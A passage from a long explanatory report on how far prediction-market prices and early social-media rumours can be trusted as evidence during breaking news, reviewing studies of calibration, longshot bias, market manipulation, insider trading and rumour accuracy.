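Both can be right, because calibration is only part of what a Brier score measures. In Le's data, Kalshi's political prices differed from the true frequencies by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for sports. Yet the political prices had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185. The outcome of an evenly matched game is hard to predict, so a price of 55 cents can match the true probability exactly and still leave a large squared error. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration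 Analysis Across 4 Domains* found that prices on professional basketball were very well calibrated several days before the game but had a high Brier score.

An assistant can learn a lot from political prices, then, but should be wary of repeating them as percentages.

### Contracts that cost a few cents

Rumours usually concern events that seemed unlikely the day before, so the relevant contracts tend to be cheap. Economists have known for decades that bettors overpay for longshots, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues looked for it in Kalshi's records from 2021 to April 2025, using each contract's last price and its prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days.

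People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents earned a small profit. Because the low-priced contracts cost so little, that large loss corresponds to a small error in percentage points. If contracts at 5 cents pay out 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of their stakes before fees. On the line the study fits to political contracts, a 5-cent Yes has about a 3% chance of paying out.

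If a market prices an event at 5% when the true probability is 3%, the error doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether the event is likely. But if the assistant uses the price as its prior and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, its final odds will be 1.7 times too high.

Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in every group, even the most heavily traded, though it was strongest in the least traded. The bias seemed to weaken in 2025.

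The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers lost 19.3 cents for every dollar they spent on contracts priced below 10 cents, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no loss. Giving each contract equal weight reduced the loss to 6.3 cents. Grouping related contracts by event and giving each event equal weight turned the loss into a gain of 4.1 cents.

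An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 19 outsiders in an election each trade at 5 cents and all lose. A second event has only one contract, which also trades at 5 cents but pays a dollar, a return of 1,900%. The average return over the 20 contracts is zero, because the one gain cancels the 19 losses. The average over the two events is 900%, because the election's return of −100% counts only once. Polymarket's events with many contracts tended to have the worst returns on long shots, so they pulled down the average across contracts.

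A question such as "Is the leader dead?" is more like the single contract than the crowded election, so it is risky to assume that its price is too high. But political long shots, unlike those in sports, lost money both per dollar and per contract. It seems reasonable to adjust the price of a cheap political contract down modestly, but not to cut it by 60% based on Kalshi's average.

*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that errors in cheap and expensive contracts can move in opposite directions as the day approaches. An average over all prices and time horizons hides both changes.

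### Counting markets that got it right

The best-known criticism of market accuracy uses a much simpler measure. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. They counted how many predicted the outcome "better than chance", which in effect means the price was on the right side of 50 cents. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt met this standard, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

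A Kalshi spokesman told DL News, in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets" and that calibration was the proper test. This is a fair criticism of the percentages. If 100 contracts trade at 67 cents and 67 of them pay out, the prices are perfectly calibrated but score only 67% by this method. An exchange that priced every eventual winner at 51 cents and every loser at 49 would score 100%, even though its prices would be far too close to 50 cents.

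Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche markets, such as the exact margin of victory or whether a candidate would say a particular word, and that these were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for market type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were no more accurate. Since most of the contracts depended on the same election, one unexpected result could have changed many of the accuracy scores at once.

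Clinton replied to DL News that the paper was not really about accuracy. Its main finding was that prices for the same outcome differed between exchanges and that daily price changes on those exchanges were largely unrelated. The prices of a Trump win and a Harris win should add up to a dollar, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not. Trading costs may explain some of those gaps. They explain less convincingly why, in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next.

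Many price movements seem to have been reactions to earlier trading on the same exchange. If traders had been responding mainly to political news, prices on different exchanges should have moved together. An assistant that sees a price jump on one exchange should look for a report that explains it and check whether prices on other exchanges have moved too. If it finds neither, the jump is weak evidence that anything has happened.

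### Markets against economists and pollsters

Markets have their best record on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found that the outcome Kalshi's traders rated most likely the day before each meeting was correct every time. The record runs from 2022 through June 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which covers about 28 decisions at the Fed's eight scheduled meetings a year.

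The usual benchmark is the market in federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the interest rate. Kalshi's advantage over them comes from a single meeting in September 2024, when the Fed was choosing between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's traders leaned towards the half-point cut, which the Fed made. Kalshi's mean error equals that of the futures if its forecast is taken as the average of its whole distribution instead of the most likely outcome. A perfect record of this kind also has the same weakness as Clinton and Huang's measure, because a correct favourite at 51% counts as much as one at 99%.

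The comparisons with economists are less dramatic but probably more representative. Five months before a Fed meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the professionals surveyed by the New York Fed. On the day inflation figures were released, Kalshi's median forecast missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's consensus of economists, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Diercks and colleagues found no significant difference for unemployment or for inflation excluding food and energy.

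The full range of probabilities was fairly well calibrated, both 28 days ahead and on the day of the announcement, except that traders gave somewhat too much weight to high inflation and high unemployment. People who buy such contracts as insurance would have this effect on prices.

Elections are a harder test, and the results depend on what the markets are compared with. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, the New York Times compared the markets' accuracy with that of statistical forecasts built from polls and other indicators. For most of the campaign the markets did no better than the forecasts, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They were more accurate near election day, when polls and forecasts were out of date.

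Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, gives the markets more credit, reporting that they largely beat late polls in identifying the winners of several key races. Polls are easier to beat than statistical forecasts, since a single poll is only one input to a forecast. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, says that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts were better calibrated than Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices. FiftyPlusOne is Morris's own site, but Morris cites the Times's analysis as well as the site's.

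Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that the markets correctly favoured the Democrats, who took both chambers of Congress, but missed a Democratic win in South Carolina. Reuters also repeats an unnamed person's claim that Polymarket's forecasts were "about 98 percent accurate". That claim is impossible to assess without a definition of accuracy. Most House seats are safe for one party, so a forecaster can name nearly all the winners without knowing anything about the close races.

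The markets had several conspicuous failures earlier in the year. In August, both exchanges gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but she lost by less than half a percentage point. In June, a candidate with about a 75% chance of advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral race finished third (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (Political Wire, 2026) also reports surprises in Brazil and Serbia.

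After the Wisconsin result, Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied, "5% is not 0%." That is a fair reply for one election. A list of upsets doesn't refute 95% forecasts either, because critics choose the cases after seeing the results. A fair test would include every 95% favourite, most of whom win without attracting attention.

Wisconsin does show the danger of correcting prices mechanically. Le's value of *b* for political contracts in the last day before closing would have raised Hong's 95% to almost 99%. The correction may improve forecasts on average while making the worst misses worse. Le's data also end in 2025, and Le leaves open whether the pattern will last. Polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong, so an assistant that treated the polls and the price as independent evidence would have been even more confident.

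### The first hours after unexpected news

None of these studies measures how well calibrated prices are in the first hours after an unexpected event, and no other published work appears to. Their designs mostly rule it out. Le counts time backwards from a contract's closing, not forwards from a piece of news, and the Polymarket trade times in the data are uncertain by about three hours. The Princeton thesis uses daily prices, and Clinton and Huang study daily changes. Bürgi and colleagues take prices 24 hours apart, and they leave out contracts with less than $1,000 in trades or a final bid-ask spread above 20 cents. Those exclusions make sense for a study of ordinary trading, but they remove many of the thin markets that an assistant might find during a rumour.

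The closest evidence is about how quickly prices move. Before the Fed's meeting in July 2025, Kalshi's implied probability of a rate cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell when employment figures were stronger than expected. Diercks and colleagues describe these responses as sharp and sensible. But employment figures come from an official source on a published schedule, and traders know beforehand what different figures would mean for interest rates, none of which is true of a social media claim that a leader has died.

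Aktuğ and Torul (2026) worked out which of nine betting platforms moved first during the 2024 presidential election. Polymarket led over five-minute intervals, and the British exchange Betfair led over hour-long intervals. This could help an assistant decide where to look for an up-to-date price, but the study didn't measure accuracy, and a price that moves first can still be wrong.

Cheap contracts during a rumour are the least studied. Le leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95, so the study's corrections do not apply to contracts like the one on Khamenei's exit, which traded at 2 cents or less the night before the strikes. Studies of long shots include such prices, but they combine contracts that have sat at 8 cents for months with contracts that a rumour has just pushed up from 2 cents to 8. The usual bias towards long shots would make 8 cents too high, but if the rumour is true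 and traders have been slow to respond, 8 cents is far too low, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

Averages over a whole exchange can't show how accurate markets are during breaking events, because they mostly describe other subjects. FutureSearch's founder writes in Asterisk that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. The same article counts 2,821 markets that monitor risks, with $3.8 billion in trading volume. These markets would be the natural place to look for sudden events.

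Even there, the sample might be too small. Distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 3% takes about 500 independent cases, and many of those markets are about the same few crises.

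## Thin markets, manipulation and insider bets

Even when a contract matches the user's question, one person with a few hundred dollars may have set its price. Suppose a rumour is spreading that a leader has died. A contract on the death has a best bid of 5 cents, and the order book shows these offers to sell Yes (the numbers are illustrative):

| Price of Yes | Contracts on offer | Cost of buying them all | Running total |
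|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 200 | $12 | $12 |
| 8 cents | 300 | $24 | $36 |
| 10 cents | 500 | $50 | $86 |
| 15 cents | 1,000 | $150 | $236 |

Buying everything costs $236 before fees and leaves a last trade of 15%. Someone who only wants that last trade can get it for about $86 by buying the first 1,000 contracts and one more at 15 cents. The midpoint between bid and ask would then be 10%. Buying the rest of the 15-cent offers may raise the displayed figure further. If the next offer is at 20 cents, the spread is 15 cents, which is wide enough for Polymarket to display the 15% last trade instead of the midpoint.

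If the true chance is 5%, the buyer gets back $100 on average from the 2,000 contracts, so the expected cost of the stunt is $136. That is also the total the sellers can expect to earn for knowing better than the buyer, and few professionals would stay up watching a market for a share of it.

### How much money is in these markets

The typical market on a crisis attracts very little of the money traded on prediction markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center estimate that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket together rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. According to Asterisk, the median market that monitors a risk has $82,000 in trading volume over its whole life. The average is about $1.3 million because a few famous markets account for most of the money.

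Other useful categories attract even less money. The median for markets on policy outcomes was about $30,000 in 2025. The median for markets on broad indicators such as inflation, which can help people interpret news, fell from $49,000 early that year to $13,000 by the end. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 that averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December, and they did.

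Volume is also a poor measure of depth. A market that trades $82,000 over 90 days averages about $900 a day, and its order book on a given night might look much like the one above. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee an accurate price either. Asterisk found that higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. It found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets, which probably include most of those that exchanges open during a rumour. One possible reason is that high volume can come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

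*Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports research by the trade publication Risk.net, which found that patchy trading in contracts on financial events gives orders an outsize effect on prices. The usual remedy is market-makers, firms that keep offers to buy and sell open and earn the spread. A few, including Jump Trading and Susquehanna, are trying these exchanges, but most are holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns, according to *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026). The markets will probably stay patchy until more of them join.

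Some of the largest bets are made outside the public order book. *Big investors turn to off-exchange prediction markets* (St. Clair, 2026) reports private deals of up to $10 million each. An assistant that reads only the exchange's figures would miss them.

In August 2026 several reports warned that a few hundred dollars could create an apparent front-runner. An article on the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, makes that claim in its headline but describes two separate cases. In one, CNN's Harry Enten quoted Kalshi's odds on the next Speaker of the House from a market with only $16,000 in total volume. Judging by the order books of similar-sized markets, a few hundred dollars might move the odds by ten points. This is an estimate, and there is no sign that anyone manipulated that market this way.

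After Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, entered the race for governor of California, a single Polymarket user spent over $44,000 on contracts that Mahan would win, and the price rose to 96%. Mahan had about 4% support in the polls. That doesn't mean he had a 4% chance of winning, but nothing in the race could have justified 96%. Other traders gradually brought the price down, but by then the New York Post and the California Post had published stories about a surge of support for Mahan, and influencers had shared the figure without mentioning that one person was behind it. An assistant that searched for news about Mahan that week could have found the price and several articles that seemed to confirm it, even though they all resulted from the same user's bets.

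### The case for welcoming manipulators

Some economists think manipulation can make prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a market in which some traders can learn a contract's true value and a manipulator wants the price near a private target. The manipulator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between price and target.

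Other traders don't know a manipulator's target, but they can guess the average target. If everyone expects a campaign to push its candidate up by five points, they discount any rise by five points, so the average target has no effect on prices. They can't predict how far a particular manipulator will depart from that average. This departure leads the manipulator to make bad bets, which makes it more profitable for other traders to know the truth. More people then research it, and prices can become more accurate on average.

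Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* warns against confusing the effect of manipulation before the fact with its effect after the fact. In theory, markets that attract manipulators can be more accurate on average once informed traders have responded, but a price may still be wrong ten minutes after someone has pushed it. An assistant answering a question about a rumour has only one price and can't tell whether informed traders have responded yet.

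The argument also holds only if there are informed traders. Before an election, plenty of people can study the polls and bet against a wrong price. In the first hour of a rumour about a secretive government, perhaps nobody outside a small circle knows the truth, and those who do may not bother to trade for part of $136.

Laboratory experiments on manipulation have had mixed results. In one that Dai and colleagues review, other traders anticipated the manipulators' orders and discounted them, so the price stayed as accurate as before. But in another laboratory, well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to distort the price ruined its accuracy and misled the people who used it to forecast.

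### What happened when researchers pushed prices

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses at racetracks and then cancelled them, to test whether other bettors would bet on the same horses. The bets visibly shortened the odds, because racetrack odds depend on how the total pool of money is divided. Other bettors showed a slight tendency to follow, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The odds were back to normal within about 20 minutes. This offers limited reassurance, because Camerer had withdrawn the bets after about 12 minutes, and a real manipulator would leave the money in.

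In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) left their bets in place. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of the two economists made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. They used a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose the candidate, so the trades contained no information. The trades took place late in the evening, when few people were watching, and totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. Prices moved by about 4% of their value within half an hour, so a 50-cent contract would have moved by two cents. Half of that change had reversed within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

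The exchange ran two markets on the same election, one on who would win the most votes and the other on vote shares. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one, the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the trades for news. When they traded in both at once, prices took about a day to return. They had expected a result like this, since someone with inside information would want to buy in both.

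They also studied a much larger attack by an unknown trader. On 15 October 2004, the price of George W. Bush's re-election on the exchange TradeSports fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the return on the contract was statistically indistinguishable from normal. An earlier attack, on 13 September, had moved the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped. Both prices recovered quickly, but if the trader wanted publicity, the October attack was a cheap way to get it. It cost about $20,000 and got into the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

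Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found far more persistent effects in a much larger experiment. They used 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, the researchers randomly chose to push the price up five points, push it down five points or do nothing. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down started at about 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

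Their explanation is that traders learn from prices. In the model behind the experiment, a trader who privately believes the chance is π and sees a price *p* adopts the belief

λ*p* + (1 − λ)π

where λ is the weight on the price. If λ is zero, traders ignore the price and bet against the push. Even then, in a simulation with 11 traders whose opinions ranged from 0 to 1, the price recovered only about 40% of a five-point rise, because cautious traders with limited money do not fully reverse it. As λ increases, the push becomes more persuasive, and at λ = 1 the price never recovers. An assistant that averages its own estimate with the market price is following the same rule, with a λ of one half.

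Some markets recovered faster than others. Rasooly and Rozzi divided the sample at the median of several measures and compared the gaps a week later:

| Measure at the time of the push | Gap after a week, higher group | Gap after a week, lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Total trading to date | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
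| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 5.3 points (yes) | 7.7 points (no) |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, though the others were in the direction the model predicts. Since nobody assigned traders to markets at random, recent trading may be a sign of a robust market without making it robust.

A push probably lasts longer on Manifold than on Kalshi or Polymarket, for two reasons. The average Manifold market in the sample had only 27 traders. An algorithm also sets the price, so it stays where the last trader left it until someone pays to move it back, whereas on an exchange with an order book a trader can post a new offer at the old price. Pushes also lasted when real money was at stake. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, the researchers pushed prices by four points at an average cost of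 $15.72, and six days later prices had recovered only part of the way.

The size of the push may explain much of the difference between the studies. A fall from 54 to 10 with no news is obviously strange, and someone will quickly buy, whereas a rise from 50 to 55 looks like an ordinary change of opinion. An assistant may therefore find the smaller move harder to spot. Small moves can still matter a great deal on a cheap contract, where a push from 5 cents to 10 more than doubles the odds.

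None of these studies reproduces the conditions of a breaking rumour. Rasooly and Rozzi, for example, left out markets less than a week old, which would exclude the contracts Kalshi and Polymarket opened on Trump over Labor Day weekend.

### Trades with oneself

Wash trading means trading with yourself or a partner to make a market look busier than it is. Suppose one person controls two accounts and passes 10,000 contracts between them ten times at 6 cents each. The exchange records $6,000 of volume, although the person has taken no risk and paid only the fees. People might do this to attract other traders or to earn exchange rewards for trading activity.

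Wash trades can also set the last price, especially when the spread between the best bid and best ask is wide. If the best bid is 5 cents and the best ask is 15, someone with two accounts can sell one contract to themself at 14 cents, producing a last trade of 14% for a few cents in fees. If the best ask is 6 cents instead, there is almost no room to do this.

Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations of manipulation in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and newspapers printed the odds. Some of the accusations concerned an early form of wash trading, in which confederates bet with each other at odds far from the market's to get publicity. They found that these fake bets, together with offers that bettors withdrew as soon as anyone accepted, had little or no effect on the prices newspapers later printed. The evidence is weak, because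 an accusation by a rival campaign doesn't prove that a bet was fake. It also covers only the effect on prices, whereas the main danger of wash trading today is that an assistant will take high volume as a sign that many people have checked the price.

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so outsiders can look for accounts that trade in circles. They can't do the same on Kalshi, whose public trade records do not identify the traders.

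### Moving the outcome instead of the price

A trader can also buy a contract at a fair price and then interfere with whatever decides the payout. Dai and colleagues studied this on Polymarket, which launched a contract in February 2026 on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over a five-minute window. Someone who holds Yes can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting price and collect the payout.

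After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when a small push matters most. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

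The researchers then examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. When that trading went against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the rest.

Both numbers partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. A large late order will overturn more outcomes even if the person behind it is innocent, and accounts picked for their profits will have made profits. The best evidence is that the unusual trading largely disappeared after Polymarket changed the rules. In August 2026 it began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final minute, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. Using the same method, the researchers identified 921 accounts that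 had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $8,000 over the next 79 days.

Traders can move the price of Bitcoin more easily than they can cause a leader's death. But some contracts on news events settle on what reporters publish, which gives traders a reason to want a false report. In contracts on what a politician will say or do, the politician or someone close to them can also decide the outcome.

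### Bets by people who know

Insider bets can make a price more accurate, even if they are unfair to other traders. If someone who knows about an operation in advance buys Yes, the purchase moves the price towards the truth. The best-known case followed the US capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. On 23 April, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission charged a US service member with insider trading in contracts related to Maduro, according to the announcement that the law firm Katten cites.

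An insider's purchase is hard to tell from a stunt because the two can look the same in the order book. Suppose the buyer in the example at the start of this section knows that the leader is dead. The purchase still costs $236 and leaves the last trade at 15%, but this time it pays $2,000.

How much an assistant should learn from the jump depends on how often such purchases occur for other reasons. If they happen on 20% of nights when a leader has died and on 2% of other nights, the likelihood ratio is 10, and an estimated 5% chance that the leader has died rises to 34%. During a viral rumour, many people buy because they have read it. If that raises the 2% to 10%, the ratio is only 2, and the 5% estimate rises to less than 10%. The same jump is therefore weaker evidence during a rumour, which is when users are most likely to ask about it.

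Researchers can sometimes measure insider trading when similar events repeat. *The Impact of Insider Trading on Forecasting in a Bookmakers' Horse Betting*, by Schnytzer, Lamers and Makropoulou, used estimates of insider trading to forecast races. Their earlier work estimated that insiders accounted for 20% to 30% of Australian racetrack betting in 1997 and 1998. An assistant looking at a rumour about one leader lacks the thousands of comparable events that racing provides, so it can't estimate in the same way how many of the buyers are insiders.

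An insider also has reason to keep the price low while buying. Michigan Public reported that a trader using the name "Magamyman" made $553,000 on Khamenei's death, but prices on the eve of the strikes did not signal them, whatever that trader knew. In June 2025, by contrast, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of a US strike on Iran's nuclear programme, while markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, according to Asterisk. It later emerged that seven B-2 bombers had been on their way. There is no evidence that insiders were responsible for the market odds, and traders may have taken Trump's threats more seriously than the experts did.

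Steve Hanke and Roger Koppl (2026) argue in *Big Players ravage prediction markets* that prices stop tracking the truth when powerful people can both bet on an event and influence it. For example, if a member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee traded on the next decision, other traders would spend less effort studying the economy and more effort guessing what the insider would do. Hanke and Koppl also quote the European Union's markets regulator, which wrote that prediction markets are "rife with insider trading".

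This seems right about research into the economy, but less so about the forecast itself. If a committee member buys "no change" because they intend to vote for it, the price becomes a better guide to the decision, which is what most users want to know. The serious harm comes if the member changes their vote to win the bet. The price may then be accurate, but only because the bet changed the decision.

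### A contract that traders misread

Resolution rules can also make a price misleading, even without manipulation or secret knowledge. Rhode and Strumpf traced the price of an Iowa exchange contract through election night in 2000. The contract would pay out on the candidate with the most votes nationwide, whether or not that candidate became president. When the television networks declared at 1:20 a.m. Central time that Bush had won the Electoral College, the price of his contract rose to nearly a dollar, although it was already apparent that he would lose the popular vote. Between 3:30 and 4:20, he fell behind in the official count as well. The price was not corrected until the next day, and the contract paid out on Al Gore.

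Traders probably thought they were betting on the presidency. For several hours, a contract that would soon expire worthless traded as if it were almost certain to pay. An assistant that had read the rules carefully and trusted the price would have told users that Bush had almost certainly won the most votes.

An unresolved dispute over the rules, like the one on Polymarket about the date of Khamenei's death, can hold the price of a Yes share well below a dollar even when nobody doubts that the event happened. If there is a 40% chance of a ruling that confirmation came too late, Yes should cost about 60 cents. Dave, Li and Newman (2026) argue in *Can prediction markets pass the institutional sniff test?* that regulated firms need credible methods for deciding whether an event has happened before they can use these markets.

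### Checking a price before using it

An assistant can test for some of these problems with data that exchanges publish, starting with the spread. If the best bid is 5 cents and the best ask is 15, the evidence supports a range from 5% to 15%, and someone could set the last trade price anywhere in that range with almost no money.

A market's depth shows how much money it would take to fake the current price. The assistant can estimate this by adding up the offers between the old price and the new one, as in the table at the start of this section. The total is a rough guide if the standing offers are similar to those before the jump. No study has established a safe minimum. A few hundred dollars is clearly too little, but people have spent $20,000 and $44,000 on pushing prices in cases that made headlines, so a deeper market rules out only cheaper manipulation.

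The last day's trading volume is more useful than the total. In the Manifold experiment, recent trading was the only measure that reliably distinguished the markets that recovered faster. A burst of trading that began with the jump is less reassuring, because a manipulator's own purchases count toward it. On Polymarket, the assistant can also check how many separate accounts traded, though one person may control several.

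How long the price has held also matters. The effects of the TradeSports attacks wore off in under an hour, and those of the Iowa trades within about a day. A 40-point jump that survives several hours of active trading is probably not one person's doing. This reasoning does not work for markets in which nobody has traded since the jump, or for small moves, since five-point pushes on Manifold were still visible two months later.

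One defence is to use an average over time, as Polymarket now does to settle its Bitcoin contracts. If the example contract cost 5 cents for 23 and a half hours and then 15 cents for the last half hour, its average over the day is 5.2 cents, so the late push barely affects it. But the average also barely reflects real news from the last half hour, which may be what the user is asking about. It is therefore better to look at both the average and the latest price, and to treat a large gap between them as a reason to search for a report that explains it.

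The assistant can then compare prices across exchanges, after confirming that the contracts would pay out on the same event by the same date. If someone manipulates the price on one exchange, it should differ from the price on the other unless traders copy the move. Faking agreement is harder because the manipulator has to pay to move both prices. But the Iowa experiment shows that manipulating two related markets at the same time can make the effect last longer, so two thin markets that agree may not be much better evidence than one.

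If a price fails these checks and no report explains the jump, the assistant can use the price from before the jump as its prior. This will sometimes mean ignoring an insider who was right. A small purchase by someone who knows about a death would fail the same checks as a prank, and an assistant that sees only the trades cannot reliably tell them apart.

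## How reliable early reports are

Looking for a report that explains a price jump only helps if the report is reliable, and many reports in the first hours of a crisis are not. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) measured this on Twitter across nine stories from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris, the Sydney café siege and Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view.

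The researchers defined a rumour as a credible claim that is hard to verify, so a rumour could turn out to be true. Journalists on the team tracked the events live. Once the facts had emerged, they reviewed the most shared tweets, marked the ones that had been rumours and recorded how each had turned out. Where possible, they also identified the tweet that settled whether the rumour was true.

In a random sample of 330 threads, each made up of a tweet and its replies, 159 rumours proved true (48%), 68 proved false (21%) and 103 were never resolved (31%). The median true rumour took about two hours to settle, and the median false one over 14 hours.

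A rumour that has stayed unresolved for hours is therefore less likely to be true than a new one. Of the rumours in the sample that proved true or false, 70% were true, and the study found that the vast majority of true rumours were settled within five hours. If, for illustration, 10% of the true rumours and 70% of the false ones were still open after that time, only about a quarter of the open rumours would be true.

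The timings are less reliable than the outcomes, because the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumour for only 41 of the 140 separate stories in the sample. Some true rumours also remain unresolved for reasons unrelated to their truth, for example because a government controls access to the only witnesses.

### Which rumours get counted

Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, published outcomes for 2,402 rumour threads from the same nine events. Overall, 44% were true, 27% false and 29% unresolved, but few of the events looked anything like the average:

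| Event | Rumour threads | True | False | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege | 522 | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| Ottawa parliament shooting | 470 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Charlie Hebdo shooting | 458 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ferguson unrest | 284 | 4% | 3% | 94% |
| Germanwings plane crash | 238 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Secret Prince concert in Toronto | 229 | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Putin missing | 126 | 0% | 7% | 93% |
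| Gurlitt art bequest | 61 | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Footballer Michael Essien has Ebola | 14 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most of the 222 false threads about Prince concern one concert that never took place, so counting threads counts the same false story many times. In *ISBC* (2026), which uses only the five large crises from this collection, 51% of threads are true and 20% are false.

The rumours about Putin most resemble those about Trump in 2025. None proved true, yet the journalists left most of them unresolved even after Putin reappeared on the eleventh day, probably because his return disproved rumours of his death but not of an illness or a failed coup. Such labels involve a good deal of judgement. A member of Kochkina's team who was not a journalist also labelled the stories from the five largest events, and agreed with the journalists only 60% to 65% of the time.

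False rumours outnumber true ones in a dataset built from fact-checkers' work. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied about 126,000 chains of retweets, all about claims that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* counts 82,605 as false, 24,409 as true and 19,287 as mixed. Leaving out the mixed ones, 77% were false, compared with 37% of the resolved threads in Kochkina's data. Fact-checkers have limited time and presumably choose claims that look wrong, whereas Zubiaga's journalists labelled every popular rumour they found about an event.

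Both collections also over-represent rumours that spread widely. In the four largest crises, a tweet needed 100 retweets to be considered. Vosoughi and colleagues found that people were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than truths, which would make popular rumours less reliable than obscure ones. But Zubiaga and colleagues found that early tweets supporting true rumours got more retweets than those supporting false ones. An assistant shouldn't treat a claim's popularity as strong evidence for or against it.

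None of these percentages can be used as a prior for a claim that a leader has died. Most rumours during a siege are about details of an event that everyone knows is happening, so it is unsurprising that many of them are right. The prior for a claim that a president has secretly died should come from how often similar claims have been true, and among these nine events only the Putin case comes close to being similar.

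### What makes a report worth more

Whether a tweet cites evidence and how certain it sounds are nearly useless for telling true rumours from false ones. In the median false rumour, 89% of the tweets that took a position before the rumour was settled included some sort of evidence, such as a link, a picture or a quotation, compared with 85% for true rumours. People also sounded about as certain when they were wrong as when they were right.

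An account's prominence was not a much better guide to accuracy. Zubiaga and colleagues ranked accounts by their ratio of followers to accounts followed, and 38 of the top 42 belonged to news organisations. High-ranking accounts tended to support rumours whether or not the rumours later proved true. This finding covers claims that were already in doubt, so it is weak evidence about the rest of what newsrooms publish in a crisis.

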